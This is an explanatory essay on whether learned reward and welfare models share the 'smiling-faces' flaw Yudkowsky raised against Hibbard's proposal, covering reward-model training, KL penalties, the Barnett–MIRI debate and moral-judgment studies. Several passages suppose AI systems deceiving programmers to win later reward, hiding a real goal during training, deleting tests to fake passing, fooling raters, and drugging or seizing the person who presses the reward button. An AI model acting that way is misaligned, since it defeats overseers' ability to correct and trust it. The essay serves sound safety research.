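# Whether learned welfare and reward models share the smiling-faces vulnerability

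## Hibbard's proposal, Yudkowsky's objection and today's reward models

The smiling-faces vulnerability is the risk that an AI system maximizing a learned measure of human happiness will produce things that score highly on the measure but that people would reject. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that very intelligent machines should take their values from a learned recognizer of happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a machine, once powerful enough, might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

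Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky had a working system to argue about. Since then, developers have come to routinely use learned scores of human approval to build chatbots. A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to score responses or outcomes, and developers use its scores to train another model. A welfare model is a learned model whose score is meant to estimate how well off or how happy people are. Many of today's versions start from language models, which have been trained on a vast amount of writing about what people enjoy, fear and regret. Some writers now hold that this better grasp of human concepts answers Yudkowsky's objection, but the objection has two parts, and a better grasp of concepts affects each part very differently.

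### The 2001 design

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) distrusted rules as a way to make machines safe. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people, but laws are ambiguous and someone has to interpret them. Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He saw learning as the core of intelligence, and learning needs values, meaning signals that strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. He therefore proposed making machines safe through their values.

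In Hibbard's design, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire what these machines learn as the innate values of a more complex machine, whose behavior receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. Hibbard added that the complex machine could learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict security prices, and use those predictions, along with predictions of health and wealth, as values too.

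Hibbard foresaw some ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximized average happiness might be reinforced when unhappy people died, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number. His model was a mother who turns her attention to whichever child needs it. He also wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest. The column contains no method for checking how the recognizer would respond to things that no human had yet produced.

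### Two objections in one

Yudkowsky discussed the design in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008 that he had circulated in draft two years earlier. He used the design as an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. A network that learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a human smile. If it did, a superintelligence whose values were defined by that network could satisfy them by tiling the galaxy with molecular smileys.

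This is a boundary error, in which the model gives high scores to some unusual inputs that people would not count as examples of the thing at all. For example, people would not consider a molecular smiley face a person, happy or not.

The other part appears near the end of Yudkowsky (2008), *Magical Categories*, a blog post about the dispute. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has a recognizer that covers every facial expression he would call a smile and no others. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and it appears to work. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can remove a person's face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. The recognizer correctly classifies all of them as smiles. This is a target error, in which the thing measured (smiles) differs from the thing valued (happiness) even when the measurement is flawless.

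More varied examples or a better network may reduce a boundary error, but developers can remove a target error only by measuring something else. Hibbard's design is vulnerable to both errors, though he could fairly answer the second in part, since he had asked for voices, body language, health and wealth as well as faces. Even so, a powerful machine might produce any of these signs of a good life without producing a good life.

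### Why the examples do not settle the category

Yudkowsky's argument for boundary error opens with a story that he could never trace to an original source. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Whether or not this happened, testing on held-out pictures from the same batch cannot expose a shortcut that works for the whole batch.

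*Magical Categories* reduces the problem to two small datasets. The first is the training data, with three smiles labelled positive and eight other items labelled negative. The second contains eleven unlabelled things that the machine encounters after it has become superintelligent.

| Items | Label in training | Category the programmers wanted | Another category that fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
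| Three human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| One new human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| Two new frowns, two new cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

Both categories fit every training label. They differ only in how they classify the molecular smileys, and nothing in either dataset favors one category over the other.

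Counting the possible categories shows how general this is. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Each labelled image rules out the half of the remaining categories that classify it wrongly. A million labels therefore divide the total by 2^1,000,000, which still leaves far too many categories to single one out. The learner settles on one because of its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some categories over others that fit the labels equally well.

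The counting argument is mathematically correct, but it applies equally to cats. No finite set of photographs logically determines the category "cat", yet trained networks recognize new cats because their bias happens to suit the task. Yudkowsky did not deny this; he called the problem solvable but not patchable. The argument shows that labels alone cannot determine how a learner generalizes, but it leaves open whether a given learner's bias would lead it to classify the molecular smiley correctly. A pretrained language model has a bias formed by a vast amount of human writing, which the network in the tank story did not have.

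Yudkowsky also makes a claim about values, which more text does not so obviously answer. Whether the Mona Lisa counts as smiling depends on the purpose of the category. Someone sorting artworks would say yes, but someone choosing rewards for a superintelligence should say no. People exclude the molecular smiley for the same kind of reason. New technology also creates cases on which people have not made up their minds. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American whose life support was fought over in court for years. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching it off was murder, because no one was on life support then and the relevant considerations played no part in the labelling. A welfare model might one day have to score something like the "tiny little agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex" that he mentions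 in passing, and there may be no settled human answer for it to learn.

### Hibbard's replies and the 2004 revision

Hibbard thought the scenario contradicted itself. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he wrote that it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He argued that even simple networks could learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already picking out individuals in surveillance video. In an email of 5 June 2006, he had similarly predicted that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they would be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than humans do, and that molecular smileys would certainly not fool it.

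In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing discriminating from classifying. Any computer can discriminate between two pictures, since they are different strings of bits, but it may still classify both as "plus", and it can do so without being wrong about any fact. Even a planet-sized network trained on the same tank photographs would have learned to classify the weather. Six days earlier, Yudkowsky had written that an AI does not receive its values as instructions it could inspect and reject, because "The AI *is* the code." Correction from outside also comes at the wrong time. A young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody labels one as a mistake, and once it can make them, the programmers' frowns weigh little against the number of smileys. A reader commenting on *Magical Categories* argued that if the machine values smiles by the count, the few it earns early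 on are trivial beside what it could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well in the meantime would be to deceive its programmers.

The distinction defeats the charge of contradiction, because a machine can have an accurate picture of the world and still act on a score that leaves out part of that picture. Hibbard made a better argument in his email of 15 June 2006. He reasoned that people must broadly agree about how to classify things, or they could not understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn this consensus if it is reinforced for classifying things as people do. The consensus that a molecular smiley is not a human is about as firm as any. Hibbard was now proposing a training signal to teach the machine the right category, rather than relying on intelligence alone to produce it.

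Hibbard took the signal from a revision he had already published, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), which replaced the fixed recognizer with two interacting sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The other learns how to behave, and is reinforced by happiness as the first set currently defines it. Hibbard also gave heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that the machine would not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure, and suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would never gain reward by killing miserable people. By 2006 he had repudiated hard-wired recognition and objected that Yudkowsky was still quoting it.

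Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because agreement is one more category the machine has to learn from examples. In place of smileys, he imagined tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories*, the machine mass-produces things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The 2004 design is also circular, a problem neither man dwelt on. The system counts agreement only from those it already recognizes as people, so a mistake about who is human would change who gets to correct that mistake.

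Yudkowsky was still too quick to dismiss continual relearning. It helps as long as people remain in control of it, because they can label each false smile as it turns up. The 2001 design has no such means of correction. It remains disputed whether the errors surface one at a time while correction is possible, or mostly after it no longer is.

Hibbard later worked on the related problem of "wireheading", in which an agent deludes itself by tampering with its own inputs. In a 2012 paper, he argued that if the agent's utility function refers to its learned model of the environment, self-delusion gets a low value and the agent will not choose it. This helps against a machine that tampers with its own camera, but it does not determine what counts as happiness within that model. That September, Hibbard published a note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column" (his proposal had appeared in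 the VisFiles column). In December he became a research associate at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Loosemore's checking code

Richard Loosemore revived the charge of incoherence in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He called the galaxy-tiling machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and proposed to stop it with checking code, a part of the program that steps in at any hint of a mismatch between what the machine plans and what its programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). In the passages that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky concedes that the idea is extremely good but objects that a machine with a preference such as "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code" might best satisfy it by rewiring the programmers'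 brains.

Loosemore found this absurd. He argued that a machine that must ask people before acting would rewire them first and ask afterwards only if efficiency outranked every other consideration, and that a designer can put efficiency near the bottom of the list.

Loosemore described a check that can veto a plan but gives the machine no reward, whereas Yudkowsky described a quantity to maximize, which makes any way of raising it a candidate, including brain surgery. A veto avoids that problem, but it still has to classify correctly what counts as a mismatch and what counts as asking, so some of the boundary problem returns. The dominant way of training chatbots is closer to Yudkowsky's version, with human approval as the score to raise.

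Loosemore also argued more broadly that the doomsday scenarios presuppose a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine can never second-guess its own conclusions. He tied this doctrine to designs built from explicit logical propositions and a utility number, none of which had ever reached general intelligence. Human minds, of which there are some seven billion working examples, seem to him to reach conclusions by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that context can overrule a bizarre result. The internal workings of a modern neural network look more like Loosemore's picture of the mind than like the logical machine he was attacking. But a reward model still reduces all of that context to a single number, and training optimizes for that number.

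### How developers make a reward model

The usual recipe begins with a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers replace its final layer, which gave probabilities for the next word, with one that gives a single number r. They then collect comparisons. A person reads a request and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Training adjusts the network so that its scores predict these choices according to the formula

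P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the network gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 82%. If the person did choose A, the training penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and the training procedure shifts the scores to make such penalties smaller on average.

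The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.0 is not an amount of happiness or of anything else. The comparisons also constrain scores only for the kinds of answers that people compared. The network still scores answers unlike these, and nothing in the formula keeps those scores low, so boundary errors can occur there. Target errors enter earlier, during the comparisons, because a person who spends two minutes on one may prefer a confident and flattering answer to a correct one.

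Today's reward models closely parallel Hibbard's proposal. The reward model serves as his simple recognizer, but uses choices between answers instead of facial expressions. Training a second model on its scores corresponds to his second step. Some developers also collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and retrain the reward model, which resembles the 2004 revision. Hibbard did not have pretrained models to start from, and any argument that Yudkowsky's objection has weakened depends largely on this difference.

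### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

A flawed score does little harm until somebody optimizes against it. The simplest way to do so is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

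KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the outputs from those of the starting model. It is the natural logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the responses the optimized system gives, and is measured in nats. If every response had become ten times as probable, the divergence would be ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Best-of-n moves the outputs at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, and it can only select responses that the original model wrote. Reinforcement learning can move them much further, so developers commonly maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting one.

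The best possible solution to that problem makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model writes a freak response, the textual counterpart of a molecular smiley, a million times less often than some good ordinary response, and the reward model wrongly scores the freak response 5 points higher. With β = 1, the freak response's probability relative to the good one rises by a factor of e^5, about 148, which still leaves it thousands of times rarer. With β = 0.25, the same scoring error raises it by a factor of e^20, about 485 million, which makes the freak response about 485 times more common than the good one.

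A KL penalty gives much less protection against target error. If the starting model already flatters its users fairly often, more flattery adds few nats of divergence. Under either kind of error, developers can push a score past the point where raising it further makes the results worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Hibbard's machine aims at human happiness, whereas developers use a reward model to shape a chatbot during training, which doesn't imply that the finished chatbot pursues a high score.

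### Four questions for each case

Four questions help distinguish the vulnerability from a mere resemblance. The first is what the score measured, since the target can be wrong before any training starts. Hibbard proposed to measure outward expressions of happiness and, after 2004, human agreement about them. The second is how well the model judged ordinary inputs. Yudkowsky worried about recognizers that pass every normal test, whereas a model that fails on everyday cases is simply a bad model. Nobody built Hibbard's recognizer, and the surveillance systems he cited identified people, not their moods.

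The third question is whether optimization found high-scoring results that people rejected and, if so, whether the model had misclassified them or the target itself was wrong. The molecular smileys of 2006 and the wired faces of 2008 both came from arguments, not experiments. The last question is what limited the damage, which could be a KL penalty, a small n, a person who noticed, or just a weak optimizer. In the 2001 design, the only limit was the optimizer's weakness.

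## GPT-4 as a test of whether human values can be learned

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about a recognizer that nobody had built. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was closer to one, since it could discuss in ordinary English whether an outcome was good or bad. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, argued that its answers were good enough to change the debate. This is the main argument that modern models escape the smiling-faces vulnerability, although Barnett was addressing a wider body of writing than the exchange with Hibbard.

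### Barnett's argument

Barnett began with what Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote before language models were very useful. They described a "value identification problem", which was how to tell an advanced machine which outcomes are valuable, in a form it could use as a goal. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls any simple goal one might program into an AI "almost certainly wrong". Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with a device that grants wishes literally. Someone who wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building may see her thrown out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells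 it to fill a cauldron.

Barnett distinguished understanding human values from supplying a function that scores outcomes. His claim concerned the second, and he did not say that these writers expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. An AI might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use it to score outcomes. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, in text, whenever someone asks. Barnett considered them nearly as good as an average person's and expected the remaining gap to close soon.

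Barnett therefore thought that developers would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and treat the answer as an adequate "human value function". This would now be called a language-model judge, a language model that developers ask in words to grade an answer or outcome and whose grade they use as the score. By "adequate" Barnett meant about as good as a human. He considered a higher bar unfair because the wish in Yudkowsky's story fails for lack of judgements that any ordinary person would make.

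Barnett did not think GPT-4 had shown how to make an AI care about the function, so he left that second problem open. He concluded only that MIRI's writers had expected both problems to be hard, that one now looked much easier, and that the writers should become somewhat more optimistic.

A year later Barnett stood by this but regretted his careless wording, and restated the point in terms of behavior. He recalled that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant, which is good evidence that today's assistants don't behave like the broom. It is weaker evidence about a language-model judge, because an assistant that fills the cauldron sensibly isn't searching for the plan a judge would score highest.

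### Knowing and caring

Barnett addressed three MIRI writers, Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who all replied that he had focused on the easy part of the problem. Bensinger had summed up their position in 2013 as "The genie knows, but doesn't care", meaning that a superintelligence would work out what its makers had meant but still pursue the goal they had actually given it.

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would give a thumbs-up. He argued that human values contain a great deal of information, and that the hard part is making an AI want all of it, not just predict it. In his analogy, better prediction helps with this only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay had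 always been about the complexity of what an AI must be made to value. He conceded that having language models at the center of AI would be a small gain for safety, but he thought the opacity of deep learning was a much larger loss.

Bensinger argued that an AI should come to know human values much more easily than it comes to care about them. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because bad reasoning about one subject tends to spoil its reasoning about others, but an AI with bad values can do astrophysics as well as one with good values. The commenter 1a3orn objected that training bites back against whatever the developers choose to penalize, so if half the training examples concern good conduct, a model is penalized as much for bad conduct as for false statements. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that developers are training to make diamonds. Suppose its real goal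 is to calculate digits of pi, and it believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to achieve that. Training would not correct this goal, because the AI behaves exactly as it would if it sincerely wanted to make diamonds.

1a3orn was right about how training works, and chatbots' generally decent behavior supports this. But a penalty can be no more accurate than the score it is based on. When the score comes from a learned judge, training reinforces any bad conduct that the judge scores highly.

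The dispute over caring continued in the discussion of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026). One commenter maintained that no publicly known method reliably gives a language model preferences about the world itself, as opposed to signs of success that it can observe. Another replied that current coding models are less likely than earlier ones to delete all of a program's tests to get a passing result. This shows that developers can reduce a known way of faking success, but not whether the newer models aim at working programs or at more demanding signs of success.

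### A short message and a wrong target

Barnett's defenders argued that if human values take a million bits to describe, an AI could not be expected to acquire them by luck. Once a good judge of those values exists, however, they said a developer needs only a short instruction to ask it what is good. Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks its context, while a language model could be built into the AI's own reasoning.

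A further, stronger objection is that a model with richer concepts makes human values easier to specify, but also makes everything else easier to specify, including the wrong targets. Which target is learned depends on how the right one compares with its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner favors simpler targets, so that each extra bit of description halves a target's chances. If "what is good for people" takes 1,000 bits to specify and "what raters approve of" takes 990, the wrong target is 2^10, or 1,024, times more likely. If a better model of the world cuts these lengths to 30 and 20 bits, the wrong target is still 1,024 times more likely.

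A few well-chosen training examples could overcome the ten-bit handicap. They would have to be cases in which raters approve of something bad or disapprove of something good. But raters supply the labels, and in those cases their labels fit the wrong target. This problem, target error, remains even if the model understands concepts better.

### Which problem the smiley-face objection addressed

"Knows but doesn't care" is a reply to people who expect a clever AI to be good automatically. Whether it is also a reply to Hibbard's defenders depends on what Hibbard proposed, and two users of the forum LessWrong argued about this in 2022. Jacob Cannell had brought up the smiley-face dispute as a prediction about machine learning that had turned out badly. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, answered that the problem had never been whether an AI would learn human values. He said it would of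 course learn them but would not care about them.

Cannell thought Habryka was conflating two designs. In the first, which Hibbard had proposed, engineers train a model to recognize happiness while the AI is still weak, then install that model as the AI's goal, so the model's understanding of happiness determines what the AI cares about. In the second, an AI with some unrelated goal comes to understand happiness because it is learning about everything. Nobody in the dispute expected the second AI to care about people.

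The texts support Cannell. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the molecular smileys come from a boundary error in the installed goal. Another participant quoted Yudkowsky's line in *Magical Categories* calling the real problem "one of communication", meaning the transmission of category boundaries, such as that of "good", that no training data can fully delineate. Habryka granted that this was a better quotation than Cannell's and that Yudkowsky's emphasis might have shifted between 2008 and 2013. So it matters to Hibbard's design whether a model can learn the category before anyone gives it power. Barnett's evidence bears directly on the boundary error, and the reply that "the AI won't care" doesn't address that error.

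Habryka had two better objections: he doubted that developers would still control an AI's training by the time it understood what people really want, and he said no one knew how to turn a classifier into an AI's goal. Cannell thought the second problem was fairly straightforward, since a classifier already maps a situation to a category and a utility function maps it to a number. Training an AI on a reward model's scores comes close to using a classifier as its goal, though the finished model need not have the score as its goal.

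Habryka's strongest objection was that the people who label the data make mistakes, and a model that predicts their labels as accurately as possible will learn to predict the mistakes too. It will learn the concept "things that look happy to humans". An AI pursuing that would become very good at fooling people, and in the extreme might produce something close to a universe of smiley faces, each convincing enough to satisfy a rater who watched a video of it for 15 seconds. This outcome would result from target error, even though the recognizer had learned its labels perfectly.

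One of Habryka's arguments is out of date. He wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, would say something "dumb and incoherent" if asked about happiness, which is not true of current models. Cannell claimed only that deep learning might produce a reasonable proxy for what people want, which earlier writers had seen no way to get. He did not defend the 2001 plan as stated.

### Everyday moral sense and concepts that are safe to optimize

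Soares's reply bears most closely on reward models. He agreed that GPT-4 could handle everyday moral questions, such as what to do if Alice is in labor and the car has a flat tire. He said he had predicted this in late 2021 or early 2022, when researchers at an AI company suggested testing whether language models had particular trouble with ethical questions. He thought the hard part was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". He expected a bad result if people found the direction inside GPT-4 that corresponds to "moral" and had a powerful AI push the world as far as possible along it.

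A judge can agree with people about almost every outcome and still lead an optimizer to a bad one. Suppose the rate of agreement is 999 in every 1,000. The judge would be an excellent moral adviser. But if an optimizer searches a million possible outcomes for the one with the highest score, about 1,000 of them will be misjudged. If even one bad outcome among those scores above every good one, the optimizer will pick it, despite the judge's 99.9% accuracy. Whether such an outcome exists depends on the size of the judge's worst errors, which the rate of agreement doesn't measure.

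Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which in long conversations seemed to him aware of many subtleties in human morality. He asked Soares to predict precisely which moral task humans can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares declined to frame it that way, because he did not think ordinary people could name a concept safe for a superintelligence to maximize either. He thought careful people could point to the answer indirectly, for example by asking for whatever humanity would choose after long reflection. As a test, he proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an indirect scheme of that kind. He expected the next generation of models to fail.

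The test is ingenious, but it measures originality in philosophy, and Soares himself called it only tangential. A model could pass it and still give a very high score to something horrible. Soares also warned against having a superintelligence act on a language model's prediction of what a person would conclude on reflection, because small flaws in that prediction could cause large differences in the outcome.

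Yudkowsky added that a value function connected to an AI has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and that a sufficiently capable AI may find it easiest to drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, since checking work is often easier than producing it and they could get help from AI tools that are less autonomous. Neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement.

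Soares considered all of this the smaller part of the difficulty. He had estimated that aiming an AI at any chosen target, even one as simple as diamond, made up at least 80% of the total. Someone could therefore accept everything Barnett claimed about values and remain nearly as worried as before.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Much of the confusion came from the phrase "human values". One reader of the whole exchange noticed that Barnett and most of the commenters used it to mean what people say when asked what they value or would do, while MIRI's writers meant what people would endorse after full reflection. Yudkowsky calls this second sense "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it for much longer.

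GPT-4 can report human values in the ordinary sense, as can an ordinary person. Reporting the values people would hold after reflection would require new moral ideas and arguments, which the reader thought were about as difficult to produce as original science and well beyond GPT-4. The reader was also unsure whether "values" in this reflective sense refers to anything definite, since people might reach different conclusions.

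Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's full ambition required reflective values, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised against attempting it first. Yudkowsky had recommended building an AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, which requires far less than a complete theory of the good. In 2022 he had also set a low standard for success, which was that the AI not take literally everyone apart. Ordinary values are more than enough for an AI to recognize that this would be bad.

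The smiley-face case is easier than the dispute around it suggests. People already reject a galaxy of molecular smileys without reflection, so a judge with ordinary values should reject it too. Reflection is needed for cases on which people have no settled view, such as Yudkowsky's tiny agent with an enormous happiness counter, or a simulated mind that feels nothing but bliss. A powerful optimizer can reach such cases because nothing confines it to situations on which people have already made up their minds.

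### How well language models judge today

Barnett based his factual premise on conversations with GPT-4. He offered to bet on it but gave no measurements. Psychologists and computer scientists have since made many measurements, which largely support his premise in clear cases.

Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick recognize moral themes in writing. They compared the models with nearly 700 people, who had made more than 250,000 annotations on over 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums. Their statistical model allowed for disagreement among the annotators instead of treating the majority label as the truth. The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of the human annotators and missed moral content far less often than people did. This supports only part of Barnett's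 premise, because recognizing that a text is about fairness is easier than deciding what would be fair.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues (2025) compared the spread of models' verdicts with the spread of human judgements on 1,618 real-life moral dilemmas, using a dataset that also included people's reasons. The models matched people when people largely agreed, but the match became much worse as human disagreement grew. The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons than people did. When people are split, there may be no correct verdict, but a judge that returns a single number hides the disagreement, and an optimizer would treat that number as settled.

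Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a column in the *New York Times*. Developers train chatbots on human approval, so one would expect high ratings whether or not the advice is better.

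Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a more worrying pattern in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also leaned more strongly toward doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would bring a better result. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

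The bias toward "no" matters more here than its size suggests, because an optimizer scored by such a judge could improve its score by rewording a plan without changing the plan itself. Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. A pretrained model may contain a sound understanding of a moral question that the finished judge does not use. A reward model built from a pretrained model carries the same risk.

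All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably stronger, so the specific error rates are probably out of date. The studies also have a design limitation that newer models do not change, because every study measured how well models did on texts or dilemmas that people had written.

### Ordinary cases and optimized ones

Barnett shows that a language model can judge ordinary outcomes about as well as ordinary people do, even before it is powerful enough to resist correction. This makes the tank story much less convincing. A current model will answer no if asked whether a microscopic smiley face is a happy person, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the example is famous and is almost certainly in the model's training data. A fair test needs strange cases that nobody has described before.

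Barnett's evidence concerned what people say they value and would approve of, so it left the target error unchanged. It also involved no optimization. GPT-4 answered people's questions, and no second system searched for the outcomes GPT-4 would rate highest. Nobody acted on the scores, so there was no damage to limit. GPT-4's agreement with people on ordinary dilemmas cannot show whether a learned concept would stay accurate under such a search. Some writers expect that a good one would, because networks trained on photographs of faces can generate convincing new faces.

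## Face generators, face detectors and adversarial training

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared learning human values with learning what faces look like. She was answering Yudkowsky's 2009 essay arguing that value is fragile, meaning that leaving a single component out of an AI's goals could ruin the outcome. For example, an AI with no equivalent of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, yet image models that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected portraits from a website that generates images of people who don't exist, and could remember only one bad failure from the site, a face made of neon green goo.

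She compared a person who writes down human values from memory and forgets boredom to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. She thought a system that learns from many examples makes smaller, different errors. She also thought an AI might carry out her values better than she does if it learned them as well as current systems learn faces.

Soares was unimpressed, and asked to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but argued that the most face-like thing possible, by the AI's measure, would not look much like a human face.

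### Sampling and maximizing

A face generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and developers train it until its images, as a group, resemble real photographs of faces. Nearly all the photographs show noses, so nearly all the generated faces have them too. A face detector takes an image and returns a score for how likely it is to show a face. Developers check those scores on ordinary pictures, so the scores of most other possible images are unconstrained. A search for the highest-scoring image includes those other images too.

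In the discussion that followed, one participant objected that the most face-like image is normal, since setting all of a generator's random numbers to zero gives its most probable face, which looks human. Another replied that probability was the wrong thing to maximize. Someone who wants a really good essay needs the one that scores highest on a measure of quality, not the most probable one. The same goes for a welfare model, because the purpose of scoring outcomes is to choose the better ones.

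The KL penalty shows how the two uses are related. Suppose the starting model is a face generator and the score comes from a detector. When the penalty's weight β is very large, the result is just the generator, as in Grace's example. As β shrinks toward zero, it matters less how typical an image is, until only the highest-scoring image that the generator could produce is left, as in Soares's example.

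Engineers often combine a generator with a classifier. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier can steer each step toward a chosen subject. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that the pictures improved when the classifier had been trained to resist deliberate attacks. The quality of the classifier's score therefore matters even when a generator keeps the output close to typical pictures.

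Grace's website used a generator, a network trained to make images that a detector accepts as real. During this training, developers keep retraining the detector on the generator's latest images. This resembles Hibbard's 2004 revision, with the advantage that people don't have to label the images, because the computer has a record of which ones it generated. One participant predicted that the faces would turn strange if developers stopped training the detector but kept training the generator.

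In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis accepted that image models don't leave out nostrils when they generate faces, and that this makes learned values less likely to omit something vital. But he warned that a function that is accurate on natural inputs isn't necessarily safe to use for an enormous search. Grace's analogy is a good answer to the worry about omission, but Davis's warning still applies to Hibbard's machine, which would use its recognizer as a target.

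### What a high-scoring image looks like

Soares offered no experiment, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports one close to what he had in mind, using animals, vehicles and rooms instead of faces. Image classification is a useful test because people agree about what a cat looks like, so there is little target error. The researchers began with networks that sort tiny color pictures into ten classes. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until a network's confidence in one class passed 90%. An ordinary network that classified about 95% of normal test pictures correctly was more than 90% confident about images that still looked like noise to people.

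Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search on CLIP, an OpenAI model that was trained on a huge collection of images and captions and so covers a much broader range of concepts. CLIP scores how well an image fits a caption. A real photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The researchers found images that scored at least 0.6 with such captions, and these also looked like noise. They could also find such images for a caption made of random letters.

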